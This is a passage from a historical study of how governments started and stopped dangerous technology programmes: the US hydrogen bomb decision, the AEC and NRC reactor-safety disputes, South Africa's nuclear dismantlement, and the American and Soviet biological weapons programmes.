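Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, pressed Truman for a crash programme. Truman complained that the military were "blitzing" him into it, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that he had little real doubt about what he would decide. On 31 January 1950 he ordered the AEC to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. In his letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department jointly, so the AEC could no longer slow it alone. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950)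 told the public that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

Formally, Truman's order was to study whether the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", was feasible. On the same day he told his secretaries of state and defence to re-examine national strategy. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that the officials who proposed this review asked whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions. It largely did, because the advisers had already explained that the Super could be proved feasible only by building and testing one.

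The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. *This Day In History* gives its yield as 10.4 megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon of a different design in August 1953 and one that used Mike's principle in November 1955.

Later evidence supports both sides of the argument. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin's government from building it, and that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. So the six advisers were probably wrong to hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. But the Soviet Union took three years to match the Mike test, so the United States could perhaps have waited a year or two without falling behind, though nobody in Washington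 could have known this in January 1950.

### What happened to the advisers and the laboratories

The advisers were about as well placed as builders can be to recommend restraint. They had made the first atomic bombs, Congress had given them a formal role, everyone at the meeting opposed a crash programme, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. They still lost because the president had the authority to decide and feared that a rival would build the weapon. This supports the outside-authority hypothesis. It also counts against a simple version of the conflict hypothesis, since these builders saw and explained the reasons for stopping.

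The builders might still have stopped the bomb by refusing to work on it. The commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the support of scientists and might not get it, but enough scientists took part. Edward Teller had campaigned for the bomb, and even Fermi helped with the calculations. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. In 1954 Oppenheimer testified that the design was too attractive technically to argue against. The conflict hypothesis fits this later stage better, because a good solution weakened the objections of people who enjoyed solving such problems.

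In September 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, after Teller and his allies complained that Los Alamos was too slow. Los Alamos still designed the Mike device, which exploded two months later. With two laboratories, the government depended less on either one's willingness to do the work.

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 and lost his security clearance in 1954. In December 1953 Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager and one of the officers who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, sent him a list of charges. They were mostly about past Communist associations but also about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, partly because of his conduct over the bomb. The commissioners, now chaired by Strauss, upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting.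 The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and said that his advice on the bomb was not a reason. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

The case was not simply punishment for a single report, since Rabi signed the more strongly worded annex and later became the committee's chairman. But minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954) from that May list only two of the eight men who had signed in 1949, Rabi and Buckley. Other scientists could see that advice against a weapon might later count against the person who gave it.

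### One agency to promote and regulate reactors

In 1954 Congress gave the AEC a dual mandate to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, calls these roles both inseparable and incompatible. Few people outside the AEC understood reactors well enough to regulate them, but the agency's success depended on persuading companies to build them.

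In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a new type designed to make more fuel than it used, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure that it could run there without endangering the public. During the AEC's review, Strauss told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962* quotes Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitting that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but adding that waiting "might delay a very important program".

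The permit required the company to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

After this dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. Instead, in 1957, Congress gave the safety advisers a permanent legal basis, made their reports on licences public and required hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were part of a bill it badly wanted, which would insure reactor owners.

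### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor core produces enough heat to melt itself even after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core again within about a minute. Otherwise the core can melt through its steel vessel and release large amounts of radioactivity. By 1970 utilities were spending tens of billions of dollars on reactors, but engineers had designed the reactors' emergency cooling almost entirely from simplified computer calculations.

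Late that year, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tried the system on a small model, and escaping steam carried the emergency water out through the broken pipe. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, is the fullest account of what followed, and is sympathetic to the critics. Primack and von Hippel accept that the model was too crude to prove that a real reactor would fail, but the test did show that the computer programs had predicted the result wrongly.

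An AEC task force wrote interim safety rules within weeks, and the commissioners adopted them in June 1971. Every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet them. That month the AEC also cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge in which fuel rods had swollen and burst hundreds of degrees below the maximum permitted temperature. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that nobody really knew what would happen in a core that lost its coolant.

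The challenge to the rules came from outside the AEC. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opposed a licence for the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. Both belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT. According to a court decision published by Justia, only one of 31 safety objections went to a hearing, and officials set ten aside as challenges to the AEC's own rules. After another licensing board questioned the rules, the AEC agreed to national hearings, which began in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) note that a board of AEC employees presided.

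The AEC refused to let the critics call witnesses or demand documents as they could in local cases, but it released many internal memoranda under threat of a lawsuit. The memoranda showed that Morris Rosen, who led the AEC's evaluation of reactor systems, and a deputy, Robert Colmar, had rejected the logic of the rules before the commissioners adopted them. Colmar wanted some reactors to run at lower power until better experiments had been done. At the hearings, the Oak Ridge metallurgist P. L. Rittenhouse read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared such doubts. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

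Milton Shaw ran both reactor development and reactor safety research at the AEC and was eager to build a successful breeder reactor. From 1965 to 1968, the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million of its reactor safety money. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had inhibited free discussion in the laboratory's reports. Shaw agreed that his office censored them in the sense of keeping out speculation.

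Several dissenters lost their positions. Rosen's superiors moved him to an advisory post as the hearings were beginning, Colmar asked for a transfer, and Haire's employer later gave him another job. Officials denied moving Haire in reprisal. In 1972 the company that ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory told its director, Alvin Weinberg, that it was firing him, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008). Physics Today's *Alvin Martin Weinberg* attributes the firing to his outspokenness about safety. In an interview with the laboratory, Weinberg also described a disagreement with Shaw over reactor designs, so safety may have been only part of the reason.

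The AEC's experts had noticed the problem early, but the managers who controlled their budgets and reports were also responsible for building reactors on time. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, was upset to learn from the hearings that the evidence for the rules was in doubt, because his staff had assured him the rules were sound. This fits the conflict hypothesis, with the conflict mainly between the engineers who studied accidents and their managers.

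In autumn 1972, before the hearings had finished, the AEC told local boards to disregard the cooling question and continue licensing seventeen new plants, arguing that the country needed their power and that they were safe enough. In December 1973 it adopted slightly stricter rules. In tests on a larger reactor in Idaho later in the decade, emergency cooling worked better than the calculations had predicted. These results largely justified the AEC's confidence, but it had licensed the plants before it had this evidence.

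### The split of 1974

In 1973 a new chairman, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research for conventional reactors away from Shaw's division and soon demanded his resignation. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress went further than Ray by passing the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

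The NRC now had its own commissioners, budget and safety research office, and no duty to make nuclear power succeed. Its safety staff no longer reported to commissioners who were also responsible for building reactors. Investigators would later recommend the same kind of separation to NASA. Weapons work remained with the development agency. However, the NRC inherited much of the AEC's regulatory staff, along with its rules and the plants it had licensed.

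Some critics thought too little had changed. In *The NRC Puts Safety Second* (1987), which The Scientist published as an extract from the union's book, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC's "primary and instinctive allegiance" was still to the industry. The union was a long-standing opponent of the regulators, but a presidential commission with no such history had also found traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in the new agency when it investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted.

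Others complained that the NRC had become so strict that it stopped the country from building reactors. President Trump made this case in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. The government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. In the order, Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" (quoted in POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026).

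The comparison exaggerates the regulator's role. Utilities had begun cancelling orders in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose, and dozens of reactors authorised before 1978 started up under the NRC. Cheap natural gas later made nuclear plants hard to run at a profit. But delay was also a problem. At the signing, Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation, called delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. An agency has reason to ask for another study when it is held responsible for accidents but not for power stations that never get built.

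### The regulator since 2025

Trump gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set the same limit for decisions on new reactors. He also told it to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. This restores part of the AEC's dual mandate, although the NRC, unlike the AEC, does not own or develop reactors. Under another order, the Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise some reactors on federal land with no direct role for the NRC, so they can both build and regulate the same plant.

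The NRC has moved faster since then. By May 2026 it had issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming, and approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. In March it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the NRC dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC replied that its general radiation standards were sufficient.

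In October the NRC allowed companies to reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects in their licence applications. It said it would still review each design independently, but it has fewer experienced people to do the reviews. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior experts and would replace them with "interns and fellows". Faster licensing shows that the agency can meet deadlines, but it will take years of reactor operation to show whether its reviews were good enough.

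Two further changes affect ways that doubts about safety emerged in the past. New rules for contested licensing hearings apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC's staff no longer have to provide a file of documents for the hearing, and that participants can withhold certain internal communications. Internal memoranda exposed the disagreement over emergency cooling in 1972. The NRC did drop a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers.

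On 17 November the NRC also published a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had questioned the Detroit reactor in 1956 and urged realistic cooling tests in the 1960s. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on new or especially important safety issues. It would no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it would lose its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the change reflected its mission. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

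## How South Africa built and dismantled its nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It completed six between 1979 and 1989 and kept the whole programme secret until 1993. The organisations that had built the weapons dismantled them in 1990 and 1991.

### A small programme with a limited purpose

The programme began as civilian research. In 1971 the minister of mines allowed the state's nuclear scientists to start secret work on explosives for mining, and in 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, approved a larger effort. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, dates the switch to weapons to Vorster's decision. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, dates it to about 1977.

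The Atomic Energy Corporation and its predecessors enriched the uranium and finished the first device in November 1979. The government then assigned the making of further weapons to Armscor, the state arms company, which opened a plant called Circle near Pretoria in 1981. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), Armscor's programme employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, only 20 of whom built the devices, and 300 by 1989. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) counts about 400 at any one time and 1,000 overall, probably because it includes the people who enriched the uranium. By comparison, the Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at its peak.

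Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates. Foreign Affairs gives about 750 million rand, less than 0.5% of the defence budget. The African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that won the 1994 election, doubted these figures because the Atomic Energy Corporation had received up to 980 million rand a year, which its civilian work could hardly have used up.

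The government planned to use the weapons for bargaining. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If an enemy, such as the Cuban troops in Angola, threatened South African territory, it would privately reveal them to the United States or another power, hoping to persuade that power to intervene. If that failed, it would announce publicly that it had the weapons or test one underground. Stumpf says the plan never went beyond its first stage. Every South African official and scientist the Institute for Science and International Security interviewed denied that the weapons were for military use, though many ANC members believed the government would have dropped them on black Africans.

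Armscor's engineers worked carefully and slowly. They did not finish their first fully approved weapon until August 1987, largely because of the safety and security tests they had set themselves. They stored each weapon in two halves, which could leave the vault together only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code. Staff weighed the uranium to the nearest tenth of a gram when they took it out each morning and again when they put it back.

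### Who wanted to stop

In September 1985 President P. W. Botha limited the arsenal to seven weapons and ended work on plutonium devices. An official told the Institute for Science and International Security that Botha was worried about rising costs. Armscor nevertheless built a larger complex, Advena, to work on more advanced weapons, and intended to replace the first seven by 2000 with models that a missile could probably carry. Advena was nearly complete when the programme ended.

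The foreign ministry made the clearest early argument for stopping. In a memorandum of September 1988, which van Wyk and Möser (2019, *1989 in South(ern) Africa*) found in the diplomatic archives, it recorded that Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation both still favoured a military programme, and that Armscor wanted to continue developing the weapons. The ministry argued that the arsenal had not deterred ANC attacks or foreign sanctions. It asked whom South Africa could use such a weapon against in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa", and warned that merely confirming the weapon's existence might provoke the superpowers to act first. The ministry was a critic, but Armscor's own building plans support its account of what the builders wanted. As the conflict hypothesis predicts, people with no stake in the work were quicker to question it, but because of secrecy very few of them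 knew enough to do so.

Van Wyk and Möser report that both builders had changed their minds by 1989. Armscor saw a better future in satellites and conventional weapons, and the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The evidence for the Atomic Energy Corporation's view is a note of a lunch in November 1989. A new president had already started to review the programme by then, so the Atomic Energy Corporation's managers may have been adjusting to a decision they expected.

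### The order and the dismantling

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He had known about the weapons for years because he had been the minister responsible for mining and energy. He quickly asked a committee of ministers and officials, including some from the armed forces and both organisations that had built the weapons, to review the programme. In November the committee recommended ending the programme, and de Klerk agreed. He later told Möser that nobody had argued forcefully against him.

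The plant that had enriched uranium for the weapons closed on 1 February 1990. On 26 February de Klerk gave written instructions to dismantle every weapon, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. A steering committee drawn from the weapons' builders and the armed forces, chaired by Stumpf, spent about five months preparing safety and security procedures before dismantling of the first weapon began in July. De Klerk also appointed an independent auditor, the nuclear physicist W. L. Mouton, who reported directly to him.

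South Africa dismantled its weapons as secretly as it had built them. Armscor sent the uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation at night, and withdrew the soldiers guarding the road after they made local people curious. At Circle, workers removed walls and dug out a concrete floor to get rid of radioactive traces. An Armscor official said they wanted the room clean enough that the government could plausibly deny the programme had ever existed.

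South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Stumpf says the dismantling was essentially complete by then, but the last of the weapons uranium did not reach the Atomic Energy Corporation until the night of 5 September, eight weeks later and ten days before South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect.

### The disclosure and the inspectors

The treaty did not require new members to admit to past weapons, and South Africa stayed silent for almost two more years. Officials feared hostile inspections like those in Iraq and thought the country's political strife made an admission difficult. IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991 and soon became suspicious of a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, but confidentiality rules prevented them from saying so publicly. In late 1992 the ANC accused the government of hiding material. On 24 March 1993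 De Klerk told parliament about the six weapons and invited the IAEA to inspect the sites and their records (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993).

De Klerk also told parliament that Mouton had completed his task, which included ensuring that all the hardware and design information was destroyed. This was premature, because De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents only a week earlier, and inspectors who visited in April found parts, photographs and drawings that they thought South Africa should still destroy. Shredding the designs made it harder for anyone to rebuild the weapons, but it also removed evidence of what the programme had done.

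The inspectors mainly needed to know whether South Africa had hidden enough uranium for another weapon. They could check by following uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb work. An enrichment plant does not create or destroy it, so:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

The first calculation did not balance. The waste, stored in more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the weapon-grade product, but nobody had measured it accurately because it was worth little. A small percentage error in measuring the waste could therefore look like a large amount of missing weapon-grade uranium. The inspectors worked through thousands of operating records, including those of shutdowns and chemical losses, until the gap was within the normal uncertainty for such data. They also confirmed that the plant could not have made much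 more than South Africa had declared. VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*, an account of a panel discussion in Vienna, describes the surviving plant records and logbooks as crucial to this work.

To check the weapons themselves, inspectors audited the uranium transfers between Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation and compared numbers on the remaining parts with the builders' logbooks. In July 1993 they watched as South Africa filled its two underground test shafts with sand and concrete. The IAEA concluded that the weapons programme had returned all the highly enriched uranium supplied to it. However, the builders had kept no records of how they took apart the first device or how much natural and depleted uranium they had used in experiments.

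Taljaard (1995), in *Rightwing goes nuclear*, reported allegations that South Africa had built 16 weapons, not six, and that right-wing extremists had the other ten. This is very unlikely. Each weapon used about 55 kilograms of uranium, so 16 would have needed about 880, and the Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the plant produced only about 400 kilograms of suitable material in its lifetime.

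South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes. It ended the chemical programme before ratifying the treaty banning such weapons, but according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, only the nuclear dismantlement was verified internationally.

### The staff, the knowledge and the uranium

Some staff felt badly treated. In April 1994 *South Africa*, a telegram from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that laid-off scientists were threatening to reveal secrets unless they received severance pay. The copy at the National Security Archive cites South African press reports of 16 missile and nuclear scientists, who threatened among other things to name foreign suppliers of equipment. The Atomic Energy Corporation's workforce had fallen from 8,200 to 2,900 as the government cut its subsidy, so most of those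 who left had probably never worked on weapons. Sepepe, a worker who moved from Advena to the corporation's main site, told GroundUp's *Apartheid's Nuclear Shame* that people there handled chemicals without protection and that a foreman chased Sepepe out for asking why.

Melting down the uranium did not remove the engineers' knowledge of how to build the weapons. In 1993 parliament made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Circle and Advena became commercial businesses, though on a smaller scale than their managers had hoped. *A curious conversion*, an article published that year, considered the risk that their products might help another country's weapons programme.

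South Africa also kept the highly enriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to use it in a research reactor to make medical isotopes. It expected the isotopes to bring in 400 to 500 million rand over ten years, compared with 15 million from selling the uranium. The ANC also opposed a sale before the election, because it wanted a new government to take part in the decision. The Institute for Science and International Security's list of reports, *South Africa*, includes one on the country's stocks at the end of 2014. Enriching the uranium is the hardest part of making a simple bomb, so keeping the uranium made the halt easier to reverse than the dismantling of the weapons suggests.

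### Why the government gave the weapons up

The weapons had lost much of their purpose. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement that provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola. This settlement fits the timing of de Klerk's review better than the fall of the Berlin Wall, which he also cited. He had ordered the review two months before the Wall fell and more than two years before the Soviet Union broke up. De Klerk told Möser that the change in the region had left possible opponents of disarmament without arguments for keeping the weapons.

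*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers and found that the timing of the main decisions was consistent with this explanation. But it also found that the threat had always been remote and that nuclear weapons were of limited use against it. The government had built the weapons despite this weak case for them, so it could also have found a weak reason to keep them.

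De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Soon after taking office, he told his cabinet that the country should release Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, and rejoin the international community by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To sign, it had to give up its weapons. By 1993 the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions. The treaty had offered much less in earlier years, because South Africa's leaders expected other countries to keep shunning South Africa for as long as apartheid lasted.

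A less flattering explanation is that white leaders did not want a black government to inherit the bomb. Niel Barnard, who headed the intelligence service, called this an important reason, and the note of the November 1989 lunch records that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the treaty quickly in case the ANC took power. Stumpf denied that it was the deciding factor, though he thought handing over the weapons would have complicated an already difficult transition. De Klerk never gave it as a reason, but his silence is weak evidence against it because he was negotiating with the ANC when he announced the dismantling. These motives are hard to separate because they all favoured the same decision at the same time.

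### What helped with both tasks

The head of government controlled the programme directly, which made it easy to start and stop. Liberman concludes that politicians were decisive in both arming and disarming, which supports the outside-authority hypothesis. De Klerk did not have to persuade a legislature or a large workforce, since almost nobody knew the weapons existed. Truman, by contrast, had faced senators and generals who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. De Klerk's order was also an easier test of obedience than it might have been, because the weapons had become much less useful and the builders had other plans.

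Armscor could give up nuclear weapons and remain an arms company, so structural inertia should have been less of an obstacle than in an organisation that built only one thing. The programme's small size also helped, because the government had only a few hundred people to reassign or dismiss. It still handled this badly enough to cause the threats of 1994.

The builders' technical habits support the shared-capacity hypothesis more directly. Armscor's engineers knew how to handle the weapons safely, and there were no accidents during the dismantling. Staff had carefully weighed and recorded the highly enriched uranium, so inspectors could later trace it. The inspectors had the most trouble with materials the builders had considered too cheap to measure or record properly.

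Secrecy helped the builders avoid foreign interference, and later let de Klerk dismantle the weapons without a public fight with the white right wing. But it had also protected the programme from criticism for more than a decade, and it made the dismantling hard to believe. The United States had publicly renounced its biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union had secretly continued its own biological weapons programme after promising to end it. Until South Africa opened its sites and records in 1993, outsiders could not be sure that it wasn't also continuing its programme in secret.

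## The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes

The United States and the Soviet Union both developed biological weapons during the Cold War. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, but the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own at the end of 1971. It hid the programme for the next twenty years while publicly supporting a treaty against such weapons.

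The two programmes pursued much the same research. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 took up something already visible in the American programme before 1969. Only one of the programmes ended, probably because of differences in what each government wanted from the weapons and how much it knew about the people making them.

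### The American review of 1969

By 1969 the American programme was about 25 years old and, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, had finally reached fruition. It was small compared with nuclear weapons work. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes declassified papers that put the research budget at about $20 million a year and the stock of anthrax at 220 pounds. Officials who reviewed the programme in 1969 found that the government had no clear policy on chemical and biological warfare.

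The review began at the request of Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, whose department owned the weapons. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to have the National Security Council study the subject at once. Laird expected growing criticism because American use of tear gas and herbicides in the Vietnam War had drawn public attention. On 28 May, in National Security Study Memorandum 59, Kissinger told the departments to examine the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, the aims of research, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

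The departments reported on 10 November. They agreed that the United States should continue defensive research and gather better intelligence on other countries. They left Nixon to choose whether to keep lethal weapons, keep incapacitating weapons, or keep no weapons and only do research. If he chose research alone, he also had to decide whether it could include offensive work. Laird wanted research and testing only for defence and to guard against technological surprise. A State Department official advised the secretary of state to support Laird.

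Scientists outside the programme had already gone further. A study by the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying materials for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations and sent them to Kissinger in October. Twenty years earlier, DuBridge had been among those who advised against the hydrogen bomb, but Truman rejected their advice.

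Kissinger also heard from Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague, who gave him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little military use. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) reports that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing them, and that he and Kissinger renewed contact when they ran into each other at an airport. The foundation promotes Nixon's reputation, so it probably has little reason to exaggerate an outside critic's role.

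On 25 November Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". He confined future research to defence, asked Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks and supported a British proposal for a treaty. He kept the country's chemical weapons and promised only that it would not use lethal or incapacitating ones first. The advisers of 1949 had also recommended restraint on one weapon and more work on others.

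Nixon also expected political credit, which gave him a reason to act that the programme's managers lacked. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, recorded in his diary that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved such a decision.

### Toxins, destruction and Fort Detrick

The November decision left unclear whether the ban on biological weapons covered toxins, the poisonous chemicals that living things produce, and officials disagreed. Michael Guhin, an aide to Kissinger, and DuBridge both thought toxins should count as chemicals. Guhin reported in December that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought only one of the toxins in stock was worth more research. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless wanted to keep the option of developing and stockpiling toxins, whether made biologically or chemically. The Defense Department's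 civilian leaders wanted to continue research into making toxins chemically, which the United States could not yet do.

In February 1970 Nixon chose the wider ban, renouncing the stockpiling of toxins and their production for weapons, however they were made. A narrower order could have let much of the same work continue under a different name.

Before the first announcement, DuBridge had warned of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Afterwards he asked for good publicity for the destruction of the stocks. The army took this seriously. Senator Charles Mathias recalled at a 1975 hearing that the procedures were so elaborate that many scientists thought them redundant. The army destroyed the materials once, then repeated the process three or four more times, often in public. Leitenberg dates the destruction of the main stocks to 1971 and 1972.

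In July 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Nixon that his department would halve its biological research budget to $10 million. The department would no longer need its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland or its production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and Laird proposed transferring both to the health department. Nixon later ordered Fort Detrick converted to cancer research. The army kept a laboratory there for defensive work, although the Nixon Foundation describes the whole site as converted.

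Redirecting the programme gave expensive buildings a new use and some of the biologists a reason to accept the change. But the army continued its defensive research, and Nixon's order allowed whatever offensive study was necessary to develop defences. An outsider who found secret work at Fort Detrick therefore could not easily tell whether its purpose was offensive or defensive.

That same July, Guhin told Kissinger that officials did not clearly understand whether the new policy required any classified research, and cited Kissinger's own statements as examples. He recommended that the annual review Nixon had already ordered include the secret programmes. The first review, in February 1971, described how the departments were destroying the stocks. The annual reviews gave the White House a regular occasion to ask whether the departments were keeping to the decision.

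### The toxin the CIA kept

One small part of the stock was not destroyed. From 1952 the CIA had an agreement with the army's Special Operations Division at Fort Detrick, which developed and stored poisons for possible use in secret operations. In May 1975 CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a trace of cobra venom in a little-used vault in Washington. The Senate's Church Committee held hearings on the discovery that September and published them as *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976).

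Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone had ordered the destruction of the CIA's stock. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, said that Richard Helms, the director in 1970, and Helms's deputy for operations remembered clear instructions that the army should destroy it. Nathan Gordon, the chemist who had run the responsible branch, swore that no such instruction had reached him. He had learned of both of Nixon's decisions from the newspapers.

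In February 1970 Gordon drafted a memorandum proposing that a private company store the materials for the CIA. His division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided to close the project instead, and Gordon went to Fort Detrick to tell the army it could do what it liked with the materials. A few days later an army project officer, Charles Senseney, called to ask whether the CIA wanted its 5 grams of shellfish toxin before the army listed the stock for destruction. Gordon consulted two colleagues and accepted. They did not tell their superiors. The delivery also included more than 5 grams of toxin that apparently belonged to the army.

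Gordon gave the senators two reasons for keeping the toxin. The first was that it had taken years of costly research to produce and he thought it might be useful in medical studies, though he admitted that 5 grams was far more than the CIA needed for any operation during his time there. The second was that he considered the toxin a chemical and thought Nixon's announcements dealt with weapons of war. Nixon had settled the question of chemicals only days earlier by banning toxins whether they were produced biologically or by chemical synthesis. The written order went to the director of the CIA, but Gordon was relying on press releases.

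Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, treated the episode as disobedience. Senator Robert Morgan was less sure, because in the orders before him the president had renounced the poisons and asked the secretary of defence for recommendations about disposal, but had not directly told the CIA to destroy anything. Secrecy made the confusion worse. The CIA had cleared only two or three officers at a time for the project and kept few records, so nobody was in a position to notice that part of the stock was missing. The missing stock came to light after Colby had repeatedly told staff to report questionable activities and a former officer mentioned the link with Fort Detrick.

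In the introduction to the declassified papers, Wampler writes that the CIA also kept anthrax and smallpox. Colby testified that, according to Defense Department records, the army had destroyed everything it held for the agency except the toxin and the venom. On Colby's evidence, the amount kept was tiny compared with what the army destroyed. But two middle-ranking officials needed only a telephone call to get round the president's decision, and nobody senior found out for five years.

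### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire the weapons, but gives inspectors no right to check compliance.

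By the time the Soviet government signed the treaty, it had approved an expansion of its biological weapons programme that would violate it. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior figures in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the 15th Directorate of the General Staff and the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. Some of the country's most eminent scientists were among the weapons' chief promoters, whereas the American scientists with access to their country's leadership had argued against them.

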